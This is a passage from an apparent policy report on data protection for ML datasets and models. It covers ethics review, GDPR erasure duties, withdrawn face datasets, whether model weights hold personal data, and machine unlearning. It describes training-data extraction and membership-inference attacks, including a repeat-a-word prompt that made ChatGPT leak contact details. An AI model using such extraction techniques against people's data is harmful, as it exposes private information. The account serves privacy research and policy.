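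The GDPR's closest equivalent to an ethics review is the *data protection impact assessment*. Article 35 requires a controller to complete one before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Its examples include large-scale use of special category data and large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places. A European university that wanted to record a dataset like DukeMTMC would very probably need to complete an assessment first.

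The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

| | US ethics board | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A board that includes an outside member | The controller, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one |
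| What triggers it | Non-exempt research with human subjects | Processing likely to pose a high risk |
| Main comparison | Risks to subjects against benefits and knowledge | The purpose against people's rights and freedoms |
| Publicly available data | Often outside the rule or exempt | Included |
| Private companies | Usually outside the rule | Included |
| Later changes | The board must approve them first | The controller reviews the assessment if the risk changes |

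A data protection impact assessment would cover many datasets that American ethics boards never review. A company scraping millions of faces could not avoid one on the grounds that the pictures were public or that it received no federal money. The assessment's weakness is that the controller assesses itself. The controller need not publish the result, and has to seek the views of data subjects only where appropriate. An ethics board considers a narrower set of issues, but it can refuse permission.

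A rubric could reasonably include both ethics approval and a data protection assessment, but neither should count as a substitute for the other. An independent board may approve a study whose researchers have overlooked the GDPR, and a company may write a careful assessment that nobody outside the company reads.

### Other bodies that review datasets

After data is collected, a *data access committee* may decide who can use a restricted dataset, usually by comparing the applicant's plan with what the subjects agreed to. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, described similar controls in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The notice lists types of human data that need controlled access. Researchers can share these types openly if the subjects explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution finds that the risk is very low, or if federal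 law or certain international agreements require or authorise it. These controls add a review when data is released, the stage at which DukeMTMC went wrong.

The public bodies that will issue permits under the European Health Data Space will have to consider the purpose of a data use more directly than an American ethics board does. The regulation prohibits some uses, such as setting someone's insurance terms or targeting advertising. A permit would therefore be good evidence that one applicant's use of a dataset is acceptable, but a second applicant could not use it to judge whether the data was originally collected fairly.

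Chapman and colleagues suggest that an organisation without an ethics board could set one up, work with a partner that has one, or hire a commercial board, as Sony did for FHIBE. An internal board may know more about the technology, but it answers to the people whose project it is reviewing. A commercial board is more independent, although the companies that submit studies pay its fees. A rubric should at least record which kind of board reviewed the project.

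Conference checks are the weakest substitute. NeurIPS asks authors whether they obtained ethics approval or an equivalent for research with human subjects, and they can answer that the question does not apply. It can also send doubtful papers to ethics reviewers. By the time a paper reaches reviewers, the dataset's makers have usually finished collecting the data and may have published them. The reviewers of LAION-5B could have embarrassed its team or kept the paper out of the conference, but they could not have made anyone ask Lapine for consent.

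### The case for review before collection

The best argument for keeping ethics approval in a rubric is that boards review a project before data collection begins, when changes are still easy to make. A board can require a smaller set of questions, a clearer form or a locked archive instead of a public download. An auditor can read a consent form years later, but cannot undo a collection that should never have started. For similar reasons, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, whose work Mittal and colleagues cite, have proposed mandatory institutional review of large image datasets.

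A board can also find out things that documents don't show, because the Common Rule gives it authority to watch researchers ask for consent or to send someone else to watch. An observer in Atlanta might have heard how the Google contractor's workers misdescribed the face scans. Boards cannot watch every study, so this benefit depends partly on which ones they choose, but the possibility of a visit may still make researchers more careful.

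These benefits come from independent scrutiny before collection, so a rubric should reward evidence of that scrutiny. Four grades would distinguish the cases above:

| Grade | Published evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign that anyone independent considered the project | UTKFace |
| 1 | An independent office decided that no review was necessary, and the makers give its reasons | LAION-5B |
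| 2 | An independent board approved the study, but its terms are not public | MORPH |
| 3 | A named board approved the study before collection, and its published terms cover the release and permitted uses | None of the datasets above, on the evidence described |

FHIBE comes closest to the top grade, because Sony names the board and reports that the board approved the project before collection. It would be sure of a 3 only if Sony published the approval's terms on release. Under a strict reading of "independent", approval from an internal company committee would earn a 0, and a conference check after collection would not raise the grade. A proven departure from the approved plan should reduce any grade to 0, as it would for DukeMTMC.

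The laboratory's walking dataset would need two grades. The film of volunteers could get a 3 if the laboratory published its ethics approval and kept to the terms. The pedestrian clips would get a 1, because the board's only decision about them was that they were outside its remit.

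## Correcting and erasing a person's data in a dataset and its copies

An ethics board can stop a bad collection before it starts, but most people in a scraped dataset learn about it only after its release, if at all. Mittal and colleagues award the third compliance point to a dataset that lets people have their data either corrected or erased. However, their own list of GDPR provisions has separate entries for correction, erasure and objection, and each right has its own conditions.

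### Four rights behind one point

| Right | When a person can use it | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification (Article 16) | The data are inaccurate or incomplete | Correct or complete them |
| Erasure (Article 17) | One of six grounds applies, such as unlawful processing | Delete the data, unless an exception applies |
| Withdrawal of consent (Article 7) | At any time, without a reason | Stop the processing that relied on consent |
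| Objection (Article 21) | The controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task, and the person has grounds relating to their situation | Stop, unless it shows compelling grounds to continue |

Withdrawing consent does not always lead to erasure. If a hospital has a second legal basis for keeping a scan, it can stop the research that relied on consent and still keep the file. An objection leads to erasure only if the controller has no overriding grounds to continue.

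Correction can work against the person who asks for it. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a study of synthetic alternatives to real face datasets, notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark for face recognition, contains mislabelled images. If a woman's picture carries someone else's name, correcting it would let anyone with the dataset identify her, so she would probably prefer deletion. A patient whose X-ray has the wrong diagnosis may prefer correction, because the scan is useful to researchers once the label is right.

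It can also be unclear whether a label is wrong. In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a refugee's request to correct their gender in Hungary's asylum register. It held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that the authority could not demand proof of surgery. Many face datasets contain a gender that annotators guessed from a photograph. The label may be accurate as a record of that guess but inaccurate if a developer treats it as the person's gender, in which case the person has a good case for correction.

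### One request from start to finish

Suppose a German company has scraped two million faces from the web and published them as a dataset. Four of the pictures show a teacher in Lisbon. The files do not contain her name, and annotators estimated her age as 55 when she was 41.

The company should have told her that it had her data. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from somewhere other than the person must inform them within a month, including about the right to erasure. The duty does not apply if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as a scraper without contact details will usually argue. The company must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information, but a notice on its website is little use to a teacher who has never heard of the company. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), another audit of CommonPool,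 raises the same objection to opt-outs.

Suppose a friend recognises one of the pictures and the teacher writes to the company. If the company has reasonable doubts about who she is, it can ask for more information. Under Article 11, however, a controller need not collect identifying details just to be able to answer requests. If the company shows that it cannot tell which records are hers, her rights to correction and erasure do not apply unless she supplies something that identifies them, such as a link to the picture her friend saw or a recent portrait.

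The company can use a link to find one picture and any exact copies. To find the other three, it would have to compare her portrait with two million faces, which is biometric processing. It would need her explicit consent for the search and should delete the portrait afterwards. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that Clearview AI could not identify all the photographs of people who asked for deletion, because it had not tagged its images by person. Clearview sells face search, so an ordinary dataset maker would probably struggle more.

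The company must then decide whether she has a right to erasure. She could argue that it had no legal basis for scraping her pictures, or object to the processing. The company might invoke the scientific research exception in Article 17(3)(d), which applies only if the work is research with proper safeguards, and only to the extent that erasure would probably make the research objectives impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. Deleting four pictures out of two million would do neither. The argument for the exception is stronger when a dataset contains scans from 30 patients with a rare disease, because each deletion removes a noticeable part of the evidence.

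Benchmark makers might also point out that changing a test set makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones, but they could usually rerun the main models on the new version. The exception in Article 17 does not cover correction. However, Article 89 allows member states to limit the right to correction for research, so whether the teacher's age label must be corrected could depend on German law.

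Many controllers misjudge whether an erasure request is valid. Sun and colleagues count 205 violations of the right to erasure in the GDPR's first five years and attribute 41% of them to this error. Google and Microsoft still handle erasure requests largely by hand and take about six days on average to decide.

If the company agrees, it must delete the pictures along with their labels, cropped versions and thumbnails. It also has to deal with old releases, which dataset makers often keep so that others can reproduce results. On a site such as GitHub, deleting a file from the current version usually leaves it in the repository's history. Correcting the age label raises the same problem, because the wrong age remains in every earlier release.

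Article 12(3) requires the company to answer without undue delay and within a month. The company can take two further months if requests are complex or numerous, but must tell her about the extension within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

Finally, Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the teacher asks, the controller must also tell her who those recipients are. Article 17(2) adds a duty that covers erasure but not correction. If the controller has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, considering the technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that she wants them to erase links and copies.

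The Court of Justice applied these duties in 2022 to Proximus, a Belgian telephone company, after a subscriber asked to be removed from its directory. The court held that Proximus had to inform the company that had supplied the subscriber's details and the other directories that had received them, and take reasonable steps to inform search engines. By analogy, our company would have to contact every laboratory that had registered to download the faces, and could not leave the teacher to find them herself. If it had allowed anonymous downloads, it could say that it did not know whom to contact. Article 19 therefore requires less of a company that keeps no list of recipients, which is a good reason for a rubric to reward keeping one.

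### What data protection authorities found

In a 2025 joint enforcement action, European regulators checked how well controllers follow these steps. The EDPB chose erasure as the topic because people often use this right and often complain about it. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, of which 764 answered a questionnaire. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

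Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and small ones without requests typically had no procedure for handling them. The same is probably true of many research groups that publish datasets. A maintainer who reports that nobody has asked for removal has therefore not shown that the procedure works, and people may not have known they could ask.

Several of the recurring problems would affect a dataset directly:

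| Problem | Authorities that raised it | What it could mean for a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No complete, up-to-date procedure | 17 | Nobody knows who should delete a picture |
| Too little information for data subjects | 13 | People do not know that they can ask |
| Misuse of the exceptions | More than a dozen | The makers refuse every request by citing research |
| Personal data left in back-ups | Half of those responding | A restored copy brings the picture back |

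Some organisations applied exceptions automatically, without assessing each request. Others took no protective steps while they decided, although they could have restricted the processing under Article 18. For a public dataset, restriction would mean removing the disputed pictures from the download until the makers had decided.

Many organisations also anonymised data when people asked for deletion, and some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. The same could happen with images in CommonPool, whose download tool blurs the faces it detects. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* points out that users can switch the blurring off. Blurring lowers the risk for people whose faces the tool detects, but it does not erase their data, because anyone who changes the setting can still get the original picture.

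Fewer than one in ten of the organisations contacted for the survey replied, some anonymously. More than half of the respondents were public bodies such as local councils, and few did scientific research. The published figures do not show results for AI datasets separately. The results may be too favourable, because the EDPB suggests that some organisations did not reply for fear of an investigation.

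Penalties can be modest. The EDPB mentions a Dutch fine of €6,000 for a recruitment company that ignored removal requests and had no method for handling them. It also describes how some organisations test their own staff by sending them fake requests. A dataset's makers could do the same before they publish a removal form.

### What a contact address leaves out

UTKFace satisfied the third point by offering to remove an image at its owner's request. A similar contact address would let the teacher write to the company about the picture her friend saw, but it would not help her find the other three. It also would not set a deadline for the company, and her request would not reach anyone who had already downloaded the dataset.

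The GDPR requires controllers to make it easy for people to exercise their rights, to answer requests within the time limit and to inform recipients of corrections and erasures, but it does not specifically require a search tool. A published contact address is evidence of only the first of these, and it may belong to a doctoral student who left years ago. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that sites hosting datasets should link each one to a responsible contact and record its versions. This would at least give people whose data is included somebody to write to and let users check whether their copy is out of date.

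### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Deleting one person's pictures from every copy of a dataset is harder than withdrawing the whole dataset, and even that often fails. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined 946 papers that cited LFW, MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC, or datasets and models derived from them. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had withdrawn both datasets in April 2019.

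| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available from two sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a sample of about 20% | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in papers from the year after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because they could not find every derived dataset and did not study use outside published research.

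In an earlier count, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, and at least 116 of them used a derivative. If the maker of a derivative never learns that a person's picture was removed from the original dataset, the picture stays in circulation even after the original makers have deleted it everywhere they can.

Dataset makers also gave users little reason to stop using withdrawn datasets. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six datasets that had been fully or partly withdrawn, and found that only the makers of Tiny Images publicly asked people to delete their copies. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, somebody uploaded the dataset to a file-sharing site. Its licence had prohibited redistribution, but Microsoft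 had also taken down the page that contained the licence.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers who withdraw a dataset publish a report explaining why and what users should do. They also propose permanent identifiers and a central register of withdrawn datasets. Without such a register, even careful auditors can miss a withdrawal. Mittal and colleagues meant to leave out decommissioned datasets but scored VGGFace2, which Peng and colleagues list as retracted.

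Newer evidence is less complete. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The difference may overstate any decline in use, because the search relied on Google and the dataset's name and would have missed projects that used the pictures under another name. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that most of the best-known real-face datasets are no longer available from their original sources, but that people frequently redistribute them online.

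Withdrawn photographs were still entering new datasets in October 2026. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for methods that hide a person's identity in a picture. They combined four collections, including MegaFace, which its makers had withdrawn, and MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. From this pool of about 69.55 million images, they selected 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people.

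They also used software to sharpen and enlarge low-resolution faces. An altered picture no longer matches the original file, so a maintainer searching for exact copies would not find it. If someone persuaded Microsoft to delete her picture in 2019, it could still appear in the 2026 benchmark, and Microsoft would have no practical way to know.

Outside pressure sometimes works better than a takedown. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported on a dataset that the data-sharing site Kaggle had removed for violating its terms. The creator later uploaded the files to Google Drive, and staff at the publisher Springer Nature found two apparent replicas on Kaggle, which disappeared after journalists asked about them. Springer Nature planned to retract 38 publications that had used some version of the dataset. Retractions give researchers a much stronger reason to check their sources than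 a dataset's removal does.

### Datasets made of links

Removing an entry from LAION-5B deletes the link to a picture but not the picture itself, and a person who uses LAION's takedown form has to identify the entry. LAION states in its published answers on data protection that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture does not show that person. This position is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which gives a name as its first example of an identifier.

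Removing a link from LAION-5B leaves the picture online, so the next scraper can collect it again. If the hosting website removes the picture, the link stays in every copy of the dataset, but nobody can use it to download the picture. The engineer who advised Lapine's friend to contact the hosting website was therefore right about future downloads. However, this would not remove copies of her photographs that developers had already downloaded or that were on other websites.

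A website can also keep a picture online and tag that individual image as off limits to crawlers. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the tool that people use to download CommonPool respects these tags. But only the website can add the tag, and the person in the picture may have no influence over whether it does.

The skip list that LAION's engineer suggested would be dangerous for private medical photographs, because it would show readers where to find the pictures that someone wanted to hide. A safer list would contain only digital fingerprints of the links or files. Developers could compare these with their own copies, but someone without a copy would learn very little. This list would still miss altered pictures like those in the 2026 benchmark.

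In 2023, the photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures. Its lawyers replied that LAION held no copies and demanded payment for what they considered an unjustified claim. Although his request concerned copyright, the case shows that a takedown form is little evidence of how an organisation treats people who ask for removal.

### The Stack and UK Biobank

The Stack, a dataset of openly licensed source code, has a better search process. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2022. Developers can type their GitHub username into a tool called *Am I in The Stack*, see which of their repositories the dataset contains, and ask BigCode to remove them. Making the request from their GitHub account proves their identity, so they don't have to send any documents.

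BigCode removes the code in batches. Version 1.1 excluded code covered by requests that arrived by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 code covered by requests that arrived by 9 February 2023. A developer who missed the first date by a day would have waited at least 12 weeks for a version without their code. That is slow by the GDPR's standard, which lets a controller take more than a month only if requests are complex or numerous.

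The Stack's licence requires people who download the dataset to replace their copy with the most recent version that BigCode specifies, and to pass on the same terms if they share it, but BigCode cannot easily see who complies. A search for an author's username will not find copies of their code in other developers' repositories.

Most face datasets could not copy this design, because their records have no equivalent of a username. People could search for their records by face instead, but strangers could use the same tool to look other people up.

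UK Biobank, which holds health data from about 500,000 British volunteers, knows exactly who is in its dataset. It offers three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | Further contact | New data from health records | Research on existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| No further access | No | No | Yes |
| No further use | No | No | No |

These levels let a volunteer who is tired of questionnaires stop receiving them without withdrawing years of data. Under "no further use", UK Biobank also destroys the person's samples as far as it can trace them, and keeps only a minimal record for audit. It does not undo completed analyses.

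UK Biobank sends researchers lists of participants who have withdrawn, and the researchers must exclude these people from later analyses. Each project has its own participant codes, so a list is meaningless to anyone outside the project. UK Biobank has also moved most research to a cloud platform that it controls. Removing a record there is much more reliable than emailing hundreds of laboratories to ask them to delete their files. Open datasets cannot move to such a platform without giving up open downloads, and many researchers would object.

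FHIBE still allows downloads but keeps a list of who has the images, and its withdrawal terms depend on that list. According to Hutiri and Hoag, the list includes each user's affiliation and intended use. Users may not redistribute the images or make new versions of them, so the list should be nearly complete if they follow the rules.

A more technical proposal, *VOIDFace* (2025), would make copies useless after a withdrawal. The system splits each face into patches and encodes them as separate shares, which a developer cannot use for training without an additional share. If a person withdraws, a trusted third party removes the additional share and blocks further training on their face. This would work even on copies the dataset's makers cannot reach, provided nobody had saved the reassembled pictures. Models already trained on the face would not change.

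### Grades for erasure and correction

A graded scale can separate these designs, which would all earn the same point under the three-point score:

| Grade | Published evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact point for people in the data | FairFace, according to the audit of 60 datasets |
| 1 | A contact address or an offer to remove data, without a procedure | UTKFace |
| 2 | A commitment to check requests and remove data from the releases the makers control | LAION-5B |
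| 3 | People can find their own records, and users must move to cleaned versions | The Stack |
| 4 | The makers know who holds copies and tell them to remove the data | FHIBE, UK Biobank |
| 5 | The makers verify removal from downstream copies and derived datasets | None of the datasets above |

UK Biobank comes closest to scoring 5 for work on its own platform, but it cannot verify what happened to files that researchers downloaded before work moved there. An open dataset is unlikely to score above 3 unless its makers require users to register.

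A rubric should record response times separately, because a dataset can have a good search tool but slow releases. It should also give correction its own grade. FHIBE's datasheet details a deletion procedure but describes none for correcting a wrong label, so FHIBE would get a 4 for erasure and a 1 for correction.

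## Erasure after a model has been trained

Suppose the German company had already trained an age estimator on its two million faces when the Lisbon teacher wrote to the company. It deletes her four pictures and informs everyone who downloaded the dataset. The age estimator works as before, because it is a separate file with no pictures in it.

The file contains the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns a picture into an estimated age. During training, software fed the model a few pictures at a time, measured the error in its estimates, and adjusted every weight slightly:

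new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error

The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step. The step based on the teacher's picture changed the starting point for all later steps, so the company cannot simply subtract that step after training. One picture in two million usually has very little effect on the model, but copies of some training examples can be recovered from it.

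### How training examples reappear

A model has *memorised* an example if someone can extract the example, or a close copy, from it. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion by generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its LAION-5B training data. The results included near-copies of 94 training images, among them a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced when the researchers entered her name.

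The researchers chose the images most likely to be memorised, so the rate for a typical image is probably much lower. Lapine's clinical photographs would be at greater risk if many websites had copied them.

Small medical datasets are more vulnerable to memorisation, because training reuses each scan many times. Salman Dar and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on several sets of medical scans and found that the models had memorised about 37% of the patient data. About 69% of the generated scans were copies of real ones.

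Language models can also reproduce personal details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in queries.

An age estimator outputs only a number, but it may still reveal who was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, and an attacker can use this difference to guess whether a particular picture was among them. This is called *membership inference*. It matters most when being in the dataset is itself sensitive, for example if everyone in it has the same disease.

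### Whether a model contains personal data

If the weights contain the teacher's personal data, her right to erasure could extend to the model. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models do not store personal data.

The commissioner's argument begins with *tokens*, the fragments into which software splits text before training. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only weights that reflect how often "ller" follows "Mü" in different contexts, not the name itself. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these is linked to a particular person or their property. In the commissioner's view, tokens and the relationships between them have no such link.

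The commissioner also doubts that extraction attacks prove otherwise. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, so an attacker needs the training data to check it. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The $200 the researchers spent covered only the queries to ChatGPT, and they also needed expertise and had to compare the output with nine terabytes of text.

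On this view, someone who gets a false answer about themselves from a chatbot can demand a correction of the output but has no rights over the model. A company can also lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

The argument about tokens is weak, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone on its own. PPC Land's *Large language models qualify as personal data* reports that researchers also argue that the encoding format is irrelevant. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, accepted in October 2024 that numerically coded data can identify a person.

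The argument about effort is better, but it does not work for well-known people, because anyone can ask a chatbot who heads a government agency and often get the right name. Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position and treats the prompt as the key that identifies someone. Whether a model contains personal data then depends on whether its users are reasonably likely to enter such a prompt.

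### The case-by-case test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB declined to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that a query would produce the data, whether or not the user intended it

Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who obtain the model without permission. They take into account the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that only a company's staff can use may therefore pass with less testing than one that anybody can download. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice cannot pass, because its purpose is to reproduce information about that person.

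The controller has to supply the evidence. It can show that it chose its sources carefully, removed unnecessary personal data, and used methods such as *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. It should also test the model against known attacks, although a good result is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

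The test for anonymity is demanding because it covers every individual. Stable Diffusion's near-copy of the Lotz portrait is strong evidence that the tested version is not anonymous, even though most of its training images never reappeared.

The opinion then considers models that a developer built by processing personal data unlawfully:

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the developer uses it | Decided case by case. The unlawful training counts in any later legitimate-interests test |
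| The model retains personal data and another controller uses it | The second controller should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to using the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

The board differs most from Hamburg on the second situation. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model could not ignore a published ruling that the seller had trained it on unlawfully obtained scans. In the third situation, where a developer collects data unlawfully and then anonymises the model, authorities can still take action over the collection and training.

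Authorities' powers include fines and orders to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is not possible, an authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining the model would be enough.

### Rulings and guidance since the opinion

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a model contains personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025), the Court's ruling of 4 September 2025 on pseudonymised data suggests that whether such data are personal may depend on who receives them and who can re-identify the people they describe. By analogy, the same weights might be personal data for a developer that has kept the training set but not for a customer who cannot tell a real record from an invented one.

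Copyright courts have examined more closely what a model stores. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that the court held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not lasting reproductions inside a model. That month, England's High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images.

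In GEMA's case against Suno, a company that generates music, the Munich court went further and held that memorisation in the model was itself a reproduction of the songs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song.

These rulings do not bind data protection authorities, because copying a song and holding information about a person are different legal questions. But the factual dispute about what weights can store is very similar in both. The Munich court's comparison fits the extraction experiments better than Hamburg's account of tokens does.

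The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher's copyright claim against Google over the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November to leave hypothetical questions aside, although he gave provisional views on them. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that he considers both questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles.

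Regulators are also still looking for ways to measure memorisation. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) took comments until 31 August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. According to IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models*, the questions included how to estimate how much personal data a model has memorised and how to find out whether it contains a particular person's data. A controller needs good answers to both before it can show that its model passes the EDPB's test.

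The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, treat limits on memorisation as one of the safeguards that can help a developer justify scraping, so a developer has a reason to reduce memorisation even if its model will never be fully anonymous.

### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable way to remove the teacher's pictures is to delete them and retrain the age estimator from random weights. They then have no influence on the new model, provided the company also finds and deletes any duplicates and does not start from an older model trained on the pictures.

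An auditor can use the list of training files and the training logs to check whether a record was absent from training. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer could reach the same weights with or without a given record, so inspecting the weights alone cannot prove that the record was absent.

Cost is the main obstacle to handling erasure requests by retraining the model. Stability AI's founder said that training the original Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000. At that price, retraining it every month would cost $7.2 million a year.

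Retraining also leaves copies of the old model in circulation. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker with access to both the original and retrained versions of a language model can compare them to extract the deleted text. In some tests, this doubled the success rate of extraction. A developer that publishes its weights and then removes someone's data may therefore make that data easier to extract.

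### Sharded retraining

In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that reduces the computation needed to remove data from a trained model. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

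Suppose training the age estimator on all two million faces costs €10,000, and the cost is proportional to the number of faces. The company divides the faces randomly into 20 shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each, at €500 per model. The final age estimate is the average of the 20 models' estimates.

If the company removes K pictures at once, the expected number of models to retrain is about 20 × (1 − 0.95^K):

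| Pictures removed together | Expected models to retrain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | €500 |
| 4 | 3.7 | €1,855 |
| 20 | 12.8 | €6,415 |
| 100 | 19.9 | €9,941 |

The teacher's four pictures would probably be in different shards, so removing them would take nearly four times as much retraining as removing one. When 100 pictures have to be removed, sharding saves almost no retraining. If the company had known which pictures showed the same person, it could have put hers in a single shard.

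Slicing reduces the computation further. The company adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model after each stage, so it can restart from the last copy made before the deleted picture entered training. For a single deletion, this saves on average at most a third of the computation needed to retrain that shard's model.

SISA gives the same guarantee as full retraining, because no remaining model has seen the deleted picture. The auditor checks which shard contained the picture and whether the company retrained that shard's model. But the company must choose SISA before it first trains the model, and each smaller model may be less accurate because it learns from fewer examples. In Bourtoule's experiments, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large image collection.

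### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. A common method reverses the training step for the deleted examples, raising the model's error on them, while continuing to train on other examples so that the model remains useful. The aim is a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data. Researchers express this with two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models T:

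P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely after unlearning than after retraining, and vice versa.

*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes the field's move from exact methods to certified approximate ones and then to faster corrections of the weights. The certified methods come with a proof of the inequality, but the proofs usually rely on mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not meet, so developers of these networks have to rely on tests.

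A 2023 competition at NeurIPS used a problem much like the German company's. Contestants received an age estimator trained on photos of faces and had to remove what it had learned from some of those people's photos. The organisers retrained many models without those photos and measured how easily an observer could distinguish these models from the contestants'. The best entries improved on earlier methods, but the test is impractical for the largest models because it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

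Results for language models are worse. For their 2025 MUSE benchmark, Weijia Shi and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to models trained on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data.

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered supposedly deleted information by *quantising* models, which means rounding their weights to save memory. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left it with about 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after the weights were rounded to four bits. These methods change each weight so little that the old and new values often round to the same number, as 0.31 and 0.29 both round to 0.3. Developers routinely quantise models, so a user could undo the unlearning without meaning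 to.

Further training can also restore information that unlearning was meant to remove. Zora Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models only on unrelated facts and still recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Because this fine-tuning didn't teach the models the removed information again, the information must have remained in the weights.

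Most of these experiments removed facts or long texts from language models, and a single face may be easier to remove from an age estimator. A developer who reports successful unlearning should still publish tests that include quantisation and fine-tuning, at least if other people can download the weights.

Unlearning methods also assume that someone has already identified the examples to remove. If the teacher recognises herself in a generated picture, the developer must first find the training images responsible. Traceprop records information during training that helps trace an output back to its sources. Recording this information lengthened fine-tuning by 2.6% for a language model with one billion weights and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Traceprop was no better than simpler methods at finding mislabelled or deliberately planted examples.

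### Output filters

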